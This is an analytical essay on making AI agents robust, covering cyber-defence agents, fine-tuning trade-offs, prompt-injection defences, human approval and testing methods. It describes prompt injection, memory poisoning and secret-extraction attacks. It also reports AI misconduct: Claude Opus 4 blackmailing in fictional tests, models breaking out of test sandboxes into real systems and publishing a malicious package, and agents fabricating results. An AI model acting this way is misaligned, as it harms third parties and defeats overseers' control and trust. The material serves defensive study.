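Moving an agent between simulators is harder. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, trained an attacking agent in one simulator and ran it in a second, with software that translated its observations and actions. It won 99.1% of games in the first and 47.4% in the second. They then trained an encoder to make inputs from the two simulators look alike, which cut the gap from 51.7 percentage points to 15.3. The gap shrank only because the agent's win rate in the first simulator fell to 60.5%. Its win rate in the second was 45.2%, no better than before. Making domains look alike reduces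 one term of the bound, but it can increase the others if it discards useful information. The encoder was essential in a third simulator, whose inputs were much less similar, where the agent won all 20 games with it and none of 20 without it.

### When the attacker changes

An unfamiliar attacker can do more damage than a familiar one even if it is less capable. King and colleagues slowed down the two scripted attackers, BLine and Meander, by giving them a 50% chance of doing nothing on each turn. The score of the CAGE 2 winner, a defender from Cardiff University, worsened by up to 1,982%. This defender had a separate policy for each attacker and a handwritten rule for choosing between them, and the rule misclassified the slow Meander as BLine. The graph-based defender that had failed after renumbering coped well with both slow attackers, so robustness to one kind of change doesn't imply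 robustness to another.

Attackers trained against a particular defender do even better. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) trained new attackers against fixed CAGE 2 defenders. The scripted attackers never disrupted the critical service that the Cardiff defender protected. A trained attacker, on the same network and with the same set of actions but a different strategy, disrupted it in 66% of time steps.

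KEEP, a graph-based defender by King and colleagues, let the trained attacker through in 0% of steps under those conditions. Potteiger and colleagues then gave the attacker two new actions. It could flood machines with traffic to distract the defender, and it could break into them with a 10% chance of detection instead of 95%. With both actions, the attacker disrupted the service in 63% of steps.

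A defender may score worse under new conditions because they are harder for any defender, rather than because it has failed to generalise. In CAGE 4, a later challenge with a larger network and a team of defending agents, *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate attacker against each of four defenders and increased their losses by 628% on average. The average loss of one defender, KEEP, rose from 202 points to 2,084. But *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) raised KEEP's average loss from 187 points to 1,116 with a hand-specified attacker that spends more of its time on the actions that lose the defender the most points. This attacker caused about half as much extra loss as the trained one, without any search for KEEP's particular weaknesses. To separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, researchers would have to train another defender under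 the new conditions and see how much better it did.

Rice and colleagues also found that an agent's errors depend on chance as well as on the training procedure. They trained KEEP three times with the same repaired procedure but different random seeds, and its average scores ranged from −190 to −317. They know of no defender in production whose responses come from reinforcement learning, so nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators and small test networks.

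### General models without retraining

*Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) tested whether general language models need fine-tuning to defend networks they have never seen. It compared language models that had no training on the task with defenders trained by reinforcement learning, separately for each network, on networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 machines. In its system, a planner chooses which part of the network to defend for the next five steps, and an executor chooses each action there. The table gives the share of steps in which the attacker took over another machine, with the same language model in both roles.

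| Defender | Preparation | 15 machines | 100 machines | 1,010 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Retrained for each network | 5.32% | 14.88% | 17.95% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General | 1.15% | 1.40% | 1.00% |
| Trendyol-70B | Specialised in security | 1.30% | 8.70% | 14.45% |
| Qwen3-32B | General | 2.10% | 2.25% | 1.15% |
| Qwen3-8B | General | 7.10% | 6.95% | 4.60% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | Specialised in security | 6.35% | 10.20% | 1.85% |
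| Llama-3.2-3B | General | 10.60% | 17.85% | 17.00% |

The two largest general models did far better than defenders trained on the network they were protecting. Specialising models in security had mixed effects. The specialised 70-billion-parameter model nearly matched the general one on the smallest network but allowed 14 times as many takeovers on the largest. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, the specialised one did better on the smallest and largest networks but worse on the middle one.

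Using a language model only as the planner helped much less. On the largest network, three different planners gave identical results, with takeovers in 11.75% of steps, so the trained executor seems to have been the bottleneck.

The experiment ran only 20 games per setting, with one random seed and a scripted attacker. Nobody trained an attacker against the language models, though that test exposed the Cardiff defender's weakness. The reported rates also don't count machines that the defender disconnected needlessly, so an agent could do well by cutting off much of the network to prevent takeovers.

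General models also did best in a test of attacking agents. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on five versions of a network and tested them on a sixth that differed only in its addresses. This change caused agents that had learned to rely on particular addresses to fail. Prompted language models had the highest success rate, though they used more computing power and sometimes repeated invalid actions in a loop.

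### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning helps most with small models that do narrow, repetitive work. *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) reports that a model with 350 million parameters passed 77.55% of tool-calling tests after fine-tuning, at least 47 percentage points more than any other model in the comparison. Small models are appealing largely because they cost less to run. *Exstill* (2026) cites an estimate by Belcak and colleagues that a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion.

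Fine-tuning helps less as the test moves further from the training data. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, fine-tuned small models in a simulated world where every tool is labelled by its effect, such as reading, writing or deleting. On tasks like those in training, the success rates of three models rose from 4–25% to 69–99%. On tasks held out from training, they rose by 26 to 55 percentage points. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a separate benchmark, multi-turn accuracy rose only from 21.9% to 26.6%.

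Training can also matter more than size when the target is fixed. Masukawa and colleagues used a language model with 7 billion parameters to plan attacks on the CAGE 4 defenders. Its plans increased the defenders' losses by an average of 183% before training and 628% after. Plans from GPT-4o, a much larger general model, increased them by 49%. The comparison favours the small model, because the team developed the prompts for that model and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The team also tested each trained planner against the same defender used in its training, so the result doesn't show how well it would attack a new one.

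Strong general models still do better on long tasks. *AgentFloor* (2026) tested models on 30 tasks at six levels of difficulty. The best model with openly available weights matched GPT-5 overall. Leading commercial models were still better at planning over many steps, although no model was highly reliable at it. A shop could therefore use a small fine-tuned model to look up orders and a stronger one to handle a disputed refund.

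### Instructions, documents or a stronger model

Few experiments compare fine-tuning with better instructions on the same agent task, and none of those described here compares it with retrieved documents. Masukawa and colleagues came closest when they told the untrained planner to reason step by step. The added losses the planner caused fell from 183% to 52%, so an extra instruction can make an agent worse at its task. But they tested only one standard instruction, not a carefully revised prompt.

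The choice therefore depends mainly on what the agent lacks. If it lacks a fact, such as a return window that has changed from 30 days to 60, it should read the current policy. Staff can correct a document in minutes, whereas a model fine-tuned on last year's conversations may keep applying the old rule. However, an attacker might also plant instructions in the document.

If the agent has the facts but the wrong priorities, new instructions may be enough to correct them. Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* that operators can change a language-model defender's strategy through its prompt, without retraining it.

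Fine-tuning suits skills that the agent needs constantly and that instructions fail to produce. For example, Kimi-K2 almost never wrote XML tool calls correctly. Training on correct examples might well fix that, and engineers could check the result automatically. If the agent misjudges unfamiliar situations, a stronger general model is the better first thing to try. In the network-defence tests, replacing the smallest model with the largest reduced takeovers on the biggest network from 17% of steps to 1%.

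### What fine-tuning can break

A model can lose old abilities as it gains new ones, which researchers call forgetting. Potteiger and colleagues retrained KEEP against the attackers that had learned to use the new actions. The attacker with both actions had disrupted the service in 63% of steps before retraining, and it never did so afterwards. But KEEP did worse against the old attackers, even though they were still in the training mix. Its score against BLine fell from −14.9 to between −17.8 and −24.9, depending on which actions it had trained against, so its losses grew by up to two-thirds. Retraining was still worthwhile, because KEEP's losses to the new attacker fell from 894 points to about 40.

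Fine-tuning can also teach a model unintended behavior. Kovalenko and Redchych found that widely used public data for training tool use contains standard refusals, which taught a small model not to call tools. Its accuracy on one part of the Berkeley benchmark fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. Filtering the refusals out of the data brought it back up to 84.8%. Tests on tasks like those in the training data would have missed the problem.

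Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data is harmless. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data made chat models more likely to answer harmful requests, though less so than fine-tuning on harmful examples. A shop that trains its agent on polite, helpful conversations could therefore make it easier to misuse.

### Training that carried over to new situations

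Safety training has to work in domains its designers did not foresee. According to the newsletter item *How Anthropic aligns its models*, the standard chat data used in Anthropic's earlier training did not cover agents that use tools. In a test of fictional dilemmas, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of preventing this misbehaviour in older Claude models. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. The model's misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero when it was trained on conversations in which it only advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. Training also carried over when it used stories about AI systems behaving well, or documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should act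 and why.

Explanations made the training examples more effective. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that the blackmail rate fell from 22% to 15% after training on good responses alone, and to 3% when the same responses included ethical reasoning. It also reports that 3 million tokens of advice about dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens that imitated the test.

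Training on the data that most resembles the test follows from a simple reading of the domain-shift bound, and it makes sense if the test is the domain that matters. Here the test represented many situations that nobody had written down, and a model can learn to behave well in one familiar scenario without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards had a perfect score on the blackmail test. That score is much weaker evidence of how the models would behave in unfamiliar situations. Alignment training may still generalise poorly in many cases. Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods generalise much better than others, but they did not find that safety training usually generalises well.

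### Learning after release

Retraining is the most thorough way for an agent to adapt after release, but it can be slow. Potteiger and colleagues trained each attacker over 12,500 simulated games. Wolk and colleagues cite a system that ran real software on virtual machines, where each game took 20 to 30 minutes. At that speed, 12,500 games would take 174 to 260 days if run one after another. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) reduces the need for such games by collecting data on a realistic network and then doing most of the training inside a learned model of that network.

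Some agents need much less practice to adapt. One of the attacking agents that Ondřej and colleagues tested played 150 practice games on the network with new addresses, updated its weights and recovered part of its lost performance. A language-model agent can also adapt without changing its weights, by keeping notes from earlier tasks in a memory or receiving new instructions from its operator.

Retraining an agent against one attacker does not prepare it for the next. Potteiger and colleagues tested the retrained KEEP against the attackers it had trained against and the two scripted ones, but they did not train a new attacker against it. In Go, attackers newly trained against the defended agents beat one defence after another.

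An opponent can also exploit the way an agent learns. Suppose the shop fine-tunes its refund agent every month on conversations that ended without a dispute. A fraudster could make dozens of small, genuine returns and mention the same invented support agreement in each. The model might learn to treat mentions of the agreement as a sign of honesty, and the fraudster could then cite it in a large false claim. This can happen faster if the agent has memory, because the fraudster may need only one conversation to get it to save a note that such agreements are valid. That note can affect every later customer, whereas an ordinary prompt injection may affect only one task. Instructions are harder to corrupt if only staff can update them, but staff may still base the updates on misleading cases.

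An opponent can sometimes mislead an agent without influencing what it stores. The Cardiff defender adapted by working out which attacker it faced, and an attacker made it choose the wrong policy just by acting more slowly. *FOE-Dreamer* also infers the attacker's type from what the defender can observe, so an attacker that imitates another type might mislead it in the same way.

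## Limits placed around the model

Training makes an agent harder to fool, but no method tested so far stops every attack. A designer can therefore assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage the agent can do when they do. In this approach, the model only proposes actions, and ordinary software, whose rules an attacker's text can't change, decides whether to carry them out. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a gateway of this kind, which sits between an agent and its tools and blocks every call that no rule allows.

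### Checks before money moves

Suppose a lying customer or a planted comment has convinced the refund agent to pay $400 to a gift card. Before the payment goes out, the software can make these checks:

1. The call names a real tool, and every field holds a sensible value.
2. The order belongs to the customer who has logged in. The software looks this up in the shop's database and ignores what the conversation claims.
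3. The order qualifies. The return window is still open, nobody has refunded the order already, and the amount does not exceed the price paid.
4. The money goes to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the account.
5. The amount is within the agent's limit. The shop also needs a daily limit, because 200 refunds of $499 would cost it $99,800.
6. The customer has confirmed this exact refund on a screen that the model does not control. Each confirmation works only once.
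7. The software records the refund as under way before it contacts the payment service, so the agent can't pay twice if the service is slow to respond.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built checks of this sort for the retail, airline and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. They wrote 45 rules in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify proofs, and proved that the software allows a call only if it satisfies the rules. Five models made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records when run without the checks, and none when run with them. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the software only refused a call, and to 70.9% when it also told the agent which rule the call had broken.

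The guarantee holds only if the shop's records are accurate, every important call goes through the checks, and the rules match what the shop intended. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is supposed to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but its code allows only amounts below 500. A proof would not reveal this mistake, because it checks the software only against the rule as coded.

Code also can't check facts that aren't in any record. It can confirm that the agent entered "illness" as the reason for a cancellation, but not that the traveller was ill. Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested two guards against persistent, manipulative customers, one of which used fixed code checks. The guards reduced failures by only about 8% and 9% on average.

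### Minimal permissions

An agent with minimal permissions can use only the tools and tool settings that its task requires, so an attacker can't make it use any others. This assumes that someone can work out in advance what each task requires.

*Progent* (2025) reports that such limits cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, while agents completed about as many tasks as before. With a cruder defence that allowed or removed whole tools, more attacks succeeded and agents completed fewer tasks. An agent that has to pay a bill needs the payment tool, and an attacker can misuse that tool unless the software also checks who receives the money.

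Limits that are too tight block legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) let a banking agent pay only known recipients. This limit blocked seven tool calls that served the attacker, but no attack succeeded without the limit either. It also blocked a legitimate payment to a new recipient. Task completion fell from 100% to 80%, though the test had only 20 pairs of tasks and attacks.

Sankar and colleagues saw a much larger loss of success on honest tasks when they let agents read a customer's records but not change anything. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, malicious users' success rate fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success rate on honest tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Success on honest telecom tasks, which required no changes to records, was unaffected.

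### Separating planning from reading

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, divides the agent's work between two models. One, the planner, sees the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program of the steps to take. The other reads the outside text but has no tools. Software runs the program and stores the second model's output in variables, whose contents the planner never sees. The software also tags every value with its source and permitted readers, and checks the tags before each tool call (*CaMeLoT*, 2026).

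For a missing parcel, the planner might write a program that fetches the delivery record, queries the second model about whether the courier lost the parcel, and pays a refund if the answer is yes. Because no step in the program sends email and CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add new actions to the plan, a planted instruction to email another customer's address would have no effect. But CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the text is true, so a false comment that the courier lost the parcel could still trigger the refund.

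According to a summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger drop in performance on a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, where several agents share each task. Completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. For example, if a delivery record shows that an order went out in two parcels, an ordinary agent can look up the second one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step.

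In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks all succeeded because one agent copied outside text into its instructions to another, which then treated the text as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this by making agents pass such text separately from their instructions. No attack then succeeded, but completion of the maintenance tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

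### Tracking where data came from and where it may go

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Let $T(x)$ mean that $x$ is trusted, and let $R(x)$ be the set of people who may read it. If the agent produces $z$ from $x$ and $y$, then

$$T(z) = T(x) \wedge T(y), \qquad R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

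Data derived from two sources is trusted only if both sources are, and only people who may read both sources may read it. For example, if Ana and shop staff may read Ana's address, and Ben and shop staff may read Ben's, then only shop staff may read a file containing both. The software can then allow an agent to take a consequential action only if the agent's decision depends on trusted data alone, and to send data only to people who may read it.

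These rules alone would prevent most agents from doing their work, because after the model reads one untrusted comment, all its later decisions count as untrusted. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text in variables, as CaMeL does. The planner can still query a separate model about the text and restrict the reply to yes or no. This reply is too short to contain an instruction, so the shop may choose to let the agent act on it. But if the refund depends on that one reply, an attacker can trigger the refund by changing the reply alone.

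The next table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed without attacks.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Rules only | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Attacks succeeded 152 times against the agent without limits, 21 times when FIDES hid text but enforced no rules, and never when it enforced the rules. The average task completion rate across the four areas fell from 84% without limits to 50% with FIDES. Some of that loss was intentional, because many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules forbid. Using a stronger model, o1, raised completion of the travel tasks under FIDES from 41% to 68%.

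The figure of zero depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a shop would have to guess which fields an attacker could reach.

CaMeL and FIDES also treat the user as trusted. This suits an assistant that works for one person, but the refund agent's user is a customer, who may be the fraudster. So the shop still needs its checks on ownership, amount and destination.

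### Checking what the agent sends out

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues compared nine defence configurations under more than 20,000 attacks. They put three secrets, including a database access code, in a model's prompt. An attacking model then sent ten messages per round, kept the most successful ones and rewrote them for the next round. The table shows when each defence first allowed a critical leak, defined as a score of at least 0.9 out of 1.

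| Defence | Round of first critical leak |
|---|---|
| Screening incoming messages | 39 |
| Instructions not to reveal secrets | 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Ranking the shop's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 |
| All of these combined | None in 500 |

The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the prompt. Used alone, it leaked nothing in three runs of 5,000 attacks each. The defences that relied on the model to protect itself all failed when used alone, though most had looked strong in the first 25 rounds.

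Combining them worked better than those failures suggest. When Deep and colleagues removed only the filter from the full combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the highest score was 0.10. Each secret adds 0.30 to the score, so none of these replies contained a complete secret.

The filter's perfect record is also partly due to the scoring, which looked for exact matches just as the filter did. If the model had spelled out a secret backwards, the filter would have let it through and the scoring would have missed it. The researchers acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring can miss reworded or encoded leaks. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing.

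Even a perfect filter for known secrets would not be enough for open-ended tasks, because it needs a list of things the agent must never send out. The refund agent has no such list, since a customer's address belongs in a reply to that customer but not to anyone else, and an $80 refund looks the same whether or not the customer deserves it. For passwords and access codes, a simpler solution is to keep them in the payment software and out of the prompt.

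### Human approval

Many agents stop before a risky action and ask a person to approve it. This guarantees only a chance to refuse, and it relies on the person to read the request and understand what the action would do.

People asked to approve an agent's actions often approve dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of requests. Most requests are probably safe, so this alone does not prove carelessness. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. An automated check by a model blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results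 to promote that check. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, so people may be more careful in their own work.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval.

People approve fewer unsafe requests when they have better information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge requests, half of them unsafe. Volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, 32.5% with a plain log of all the agent's steps, and 24.2% with a display that combined the user's original restrictions with the overall effect of those steps. The difference between the log and the display could be due to chance. Compared with the ordinary prompt,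 volunteers using the display also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (85.8%, down from 91.7%) and took about twice as long.

The display helps because a single step can look harmless. If the refund agent asks to send a file called "report" to the shop's usual courier, a clerk may see nothing wrong, even though the agent filled the file with customers' card details several steps earlier.

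Hossain's volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the ordinary prompt, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The volunteers had no other work to do, and half the requests they saw were unsafe. A clerk who sees a hundred honest refunds for each fraudulent one is more like Anthropic's testers, so the shop should ask for approval rarely. It also has to block every route to the forbidden outcome, because an agent may try another after a refusal, as a participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described.

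### Whether a limited agent is still useful

Strict limits can make an agent less useful, as the losses under FIDES and with read-only access show. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the usual comparison is unfair, because it sets a limited agent that works alone against an unlimited one that, in practice, would need a person to approve every consequential action. They propose counting the tasks an agent completes with at most $k$ approvals. With $k = 0$, an ordinary agent using o3-mini completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks, FIDES 50.1%, and their own design, Prudentia, 59.1%.

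Prudentia gives the planner the rules so that it can choose steps that comply. Prudentia can also ask a person to vouch for a document once rather than approve each action that follows from it, so an email listing ten tasks needs one approval instead of ten.

Kolluri and colleagues assume that the person always stops an attack. Anthropic's test makes this assumption hard to believe. If people mostly click "approve", an agent that asks less often loses little protection. But vouching becomes more dangerous, because a person who carelessly vouches for a poisoned document lets the agent act on everything in it.

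How much a limit reduces task success depends largely on how well it fits the work. The rules that Sankar and colleagues wrote for particular customer-service jobs reduced it far less than read-only access did. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also found that enforced rules preserved task success for airline and retail agents. A shop can write such rules because it knows in advance what a proper refund looks like. Developers of a general assistant don't know what users will ask for, so they have to choose between broad permissions, frequent requests for approval and more unfinished tasks.

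## How to test an agent before and after release

A shop that limits what its refund agent can do still has to find out how often the agent makes mistakes within those limits, and whether the limits hold. It needs to test the whole system, because the model, prompt, tools and the checks around them all affect the outcome.

### Conditions of use and the threat model

The shop first describes the agent's work, including the products and languages it will handle, the number of requests per day, the tools it can call and how often those tools fail. Staff then decide what counts as a failure. For the refund agent, failures include wrongly paying or refusing a refund, leaking another customer's data, and making false statements, such as telling a customer that a refund has gone through when it hasn't.

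The threat model should be just as specific. For example, it might describe an attacker who has a real order and wants a refund that the policy denies. This attacker can send 50 messages before the shop blocks the account and can write in the delivery comment box, but can't see the agent's prompt. Testers who play the attacker then know what they may do and how many attempts they have.

### A copy cut off from real systems

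Some tests try to make the agent misbehave, so the shop should run them on a copy of its systems with invented customers, a payment service that moves no money and an email server that delivers nothing.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations in six of them. The models had been told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model published a malicious software package, which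 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

Telling a model that it has no internet access is therefore no substitute for blocking the connection. Before each series of tests, the shop's engineers should try to reach the internet and the real payment service from the test machines, and confirm that they can't. Anthropic lists careful checks of every internet connection and live monitoring of test logs among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

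### Edits with a known effect

Nobody can write down the right answer to every message a customer might send. Metamorphic testing, which T.Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, gets around this by comparing the results for two related inputs. As Terragni (2026) explains in *From Untestable to Testable*, each test relies on a rule of the form

$$R_i(x_1, x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; R_o\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big)$$

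If the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the relation $R_i$, the system's outputs must have the relation $R_o$. For example, if one message rewords another, an agent that handles refunds should make the same decision for both. Testers can use a single rule to check any number of automatically generated pairs.

A rule can also predict that the outcome will change. The table gives some rules for a shop with a 30-day return window and a $500 limit on refunds without a supervisor. The original request is for a $400 refund on an item bought 20 days ago, which the policy allows.

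| Change to the request | Expected outcome |
|---|---|
| Reword the message or reorder its facts | Same refund |
| Write the purchase date in another format | Same refund |
| Add an irrelevant remark | Same refund |
| Move the purchase date to 40 days ago | Refusal |
| Raise the price to $600 | Request for a supervisor's approval |

The last two rows are essential, because an agent that gives everyone the same answer would pass the first three.

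Two correct runs can use different words and tool calls, so comparing their text would produce false alarms. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) compares the final state of the database instead. For the refund agent, that means checking whether the same amount went to the same place.

Some false alarms will remain. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, using 36 rules for language tasks. On average, the models' outputs broke the rule in 18% of tests. The group checked 937 of these violations by hand, and about 62% were genuine. False alarms can occur when an edit accidentally changes the meaning or when two different outputs are both acceptable. If the 62% share held for all the violations, the true failure rate would be about 11%, so the shop should read a sample of failed tests before relying on the total.

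Random variation can also look like sensitivity to an edit. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with an "edit" that left the problem unchanged. Suppose the refund agent's decision changes in 10% of reworded pairs, but also in 6% of pairs where the message is identical. Rewording then accounts for only about 4 of the 10 percentage points.

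### Faulty tools

Engineers can test how an agent handles faulty tools by putting software between the agent and its tools to return errors or bad data. This is called fault injection.

The most important faults to include in a test are those that produce no error message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models on multi-step tasks, injecting one fault into each task. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs without an injected fault, so some of the apparent detections were probably not responses to the fault.

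An agent that misses a fault may give a confident wrong answer. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents 2,100 times with faults in files, databases and web services. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended with the agent stating a wrong or unsupported result as fact. When the system denied access to a file, 15.3% of runs ended that way, and in 78.1% the agent gave no result or said that it couldn't get the data. In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total, when the true total was $48,750.

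The refund agent could make the same mistake if an order lookup returned only two of a customer's four items. The shop should also test a payment that goes through but returns a timeout, because an agent that tries again might pay twice.

Testers need to confirm that each planned fault occurred. In 118 of Kraishan's 2,100 runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault, so those runs can't be used to measure recovery. Testers also need to run the same tasks without faults for comparison. Kraishan counted an agent as having recovered if it reached the same end state as in a fault-free run, but two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Even a harmless fault would therefore have given a recovery rate of about 63%. Removing a tool was the only fault that clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%.

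These tests can also show whether a remedy works. Kraishan added an instruction to the prompt to check every result, but detection did not improve. Kaynar and colleagues had more success using a second, stronger model to monitor the agent and code to compare the values in the agent's answer with the tools' outputs. Fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%.

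### Repeated runs

A single run of a test set gives only a rough score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the model and setup. A 2-point gain after a developer changes the prompt could therefore be due to chance. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites the same study's estimate that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs.

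Repeating each task also shows where an agent is unreliable. One coding agent solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt on average. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of being solved on each attempt, the last two figures would be about 88% and 0.5%, so some tasks must have been much easier for the agent than others.

A stable overall score can hide these differences. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The overall score varied by about one point out of 100, yet 16 of the cases passed in some runs and failed in others. The shop should read cases with mixed results first, because the agent can evidently handle them, but not reliably.

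### An example that combines the tests

ReliabilityBench combines repeated runs, edited requests and tool faults in one measure:

$$R(k,\varepsilon,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim D}\Big[\text{pass}^k\big(\text{perturb}_\varepsilon(\tau)\big) \,\Big|\, \lambda\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a task, $\text{pass}^k$ is the probability that all $k$ runs of it succeed, $\varepsilon$ is the size of the edits to the request, and $\lambda$ sets how often tools fail. An agent that handles rewordings and tool faults separately might still fail when they occur together, and this measure can detect that.

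Gupta tested two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model ran every task twice under each combination of three levels of editing, two levels of faults and two agent designs, for 480 episodes per model. Another 320 episodes tested types of fault separately, bringing the total to 1,280.

Gemini succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original requests and 141 of 160 (88.1%) with the most heavily edited ones. Both figures include runs with and without tool faults. Gupta reports a success rate of 84.0% with edits and faults combined. The evidence that some types of fault do more harm than others is much weaker. Gupta concludes that limits on how often an agent can call a tool did the most harm, but agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs with those limits and 79 of 80 with timeouts.

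The benchmark is more useful as a design to copy than as a guide to how current agents perform. Its 20 tasks are synthetic, both models are old, and two runs per combination can't measure consistency well. Gupta advises developers to expect 70–80% success in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark, but the experiment includes no production data.

### Attackers with time to practise

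None of these tests includes an opponent, so the shop also needs to test against adaptive attackers. They should attack the isolated copy within the limits of the threat model. Some should know the policy and the defences, in case real attackers learn them.

For each successful attack, testers should record how many attempts it took, how much the attacker obtained and which safeguards were active. Successful attacks are worth keeping as fixed tests, but they can't replace a search for new ones. The Go program KataGo learned to resist old attacks and still lost to new ones.

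### What a clean result proves

A test without failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.00$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule, for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who have not yet seen a complication in a procedure.

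Small tests can easily miss rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if a model produces harmful output for one prompt in 1,000, a test with 313 prompts will find no harm 73.1% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

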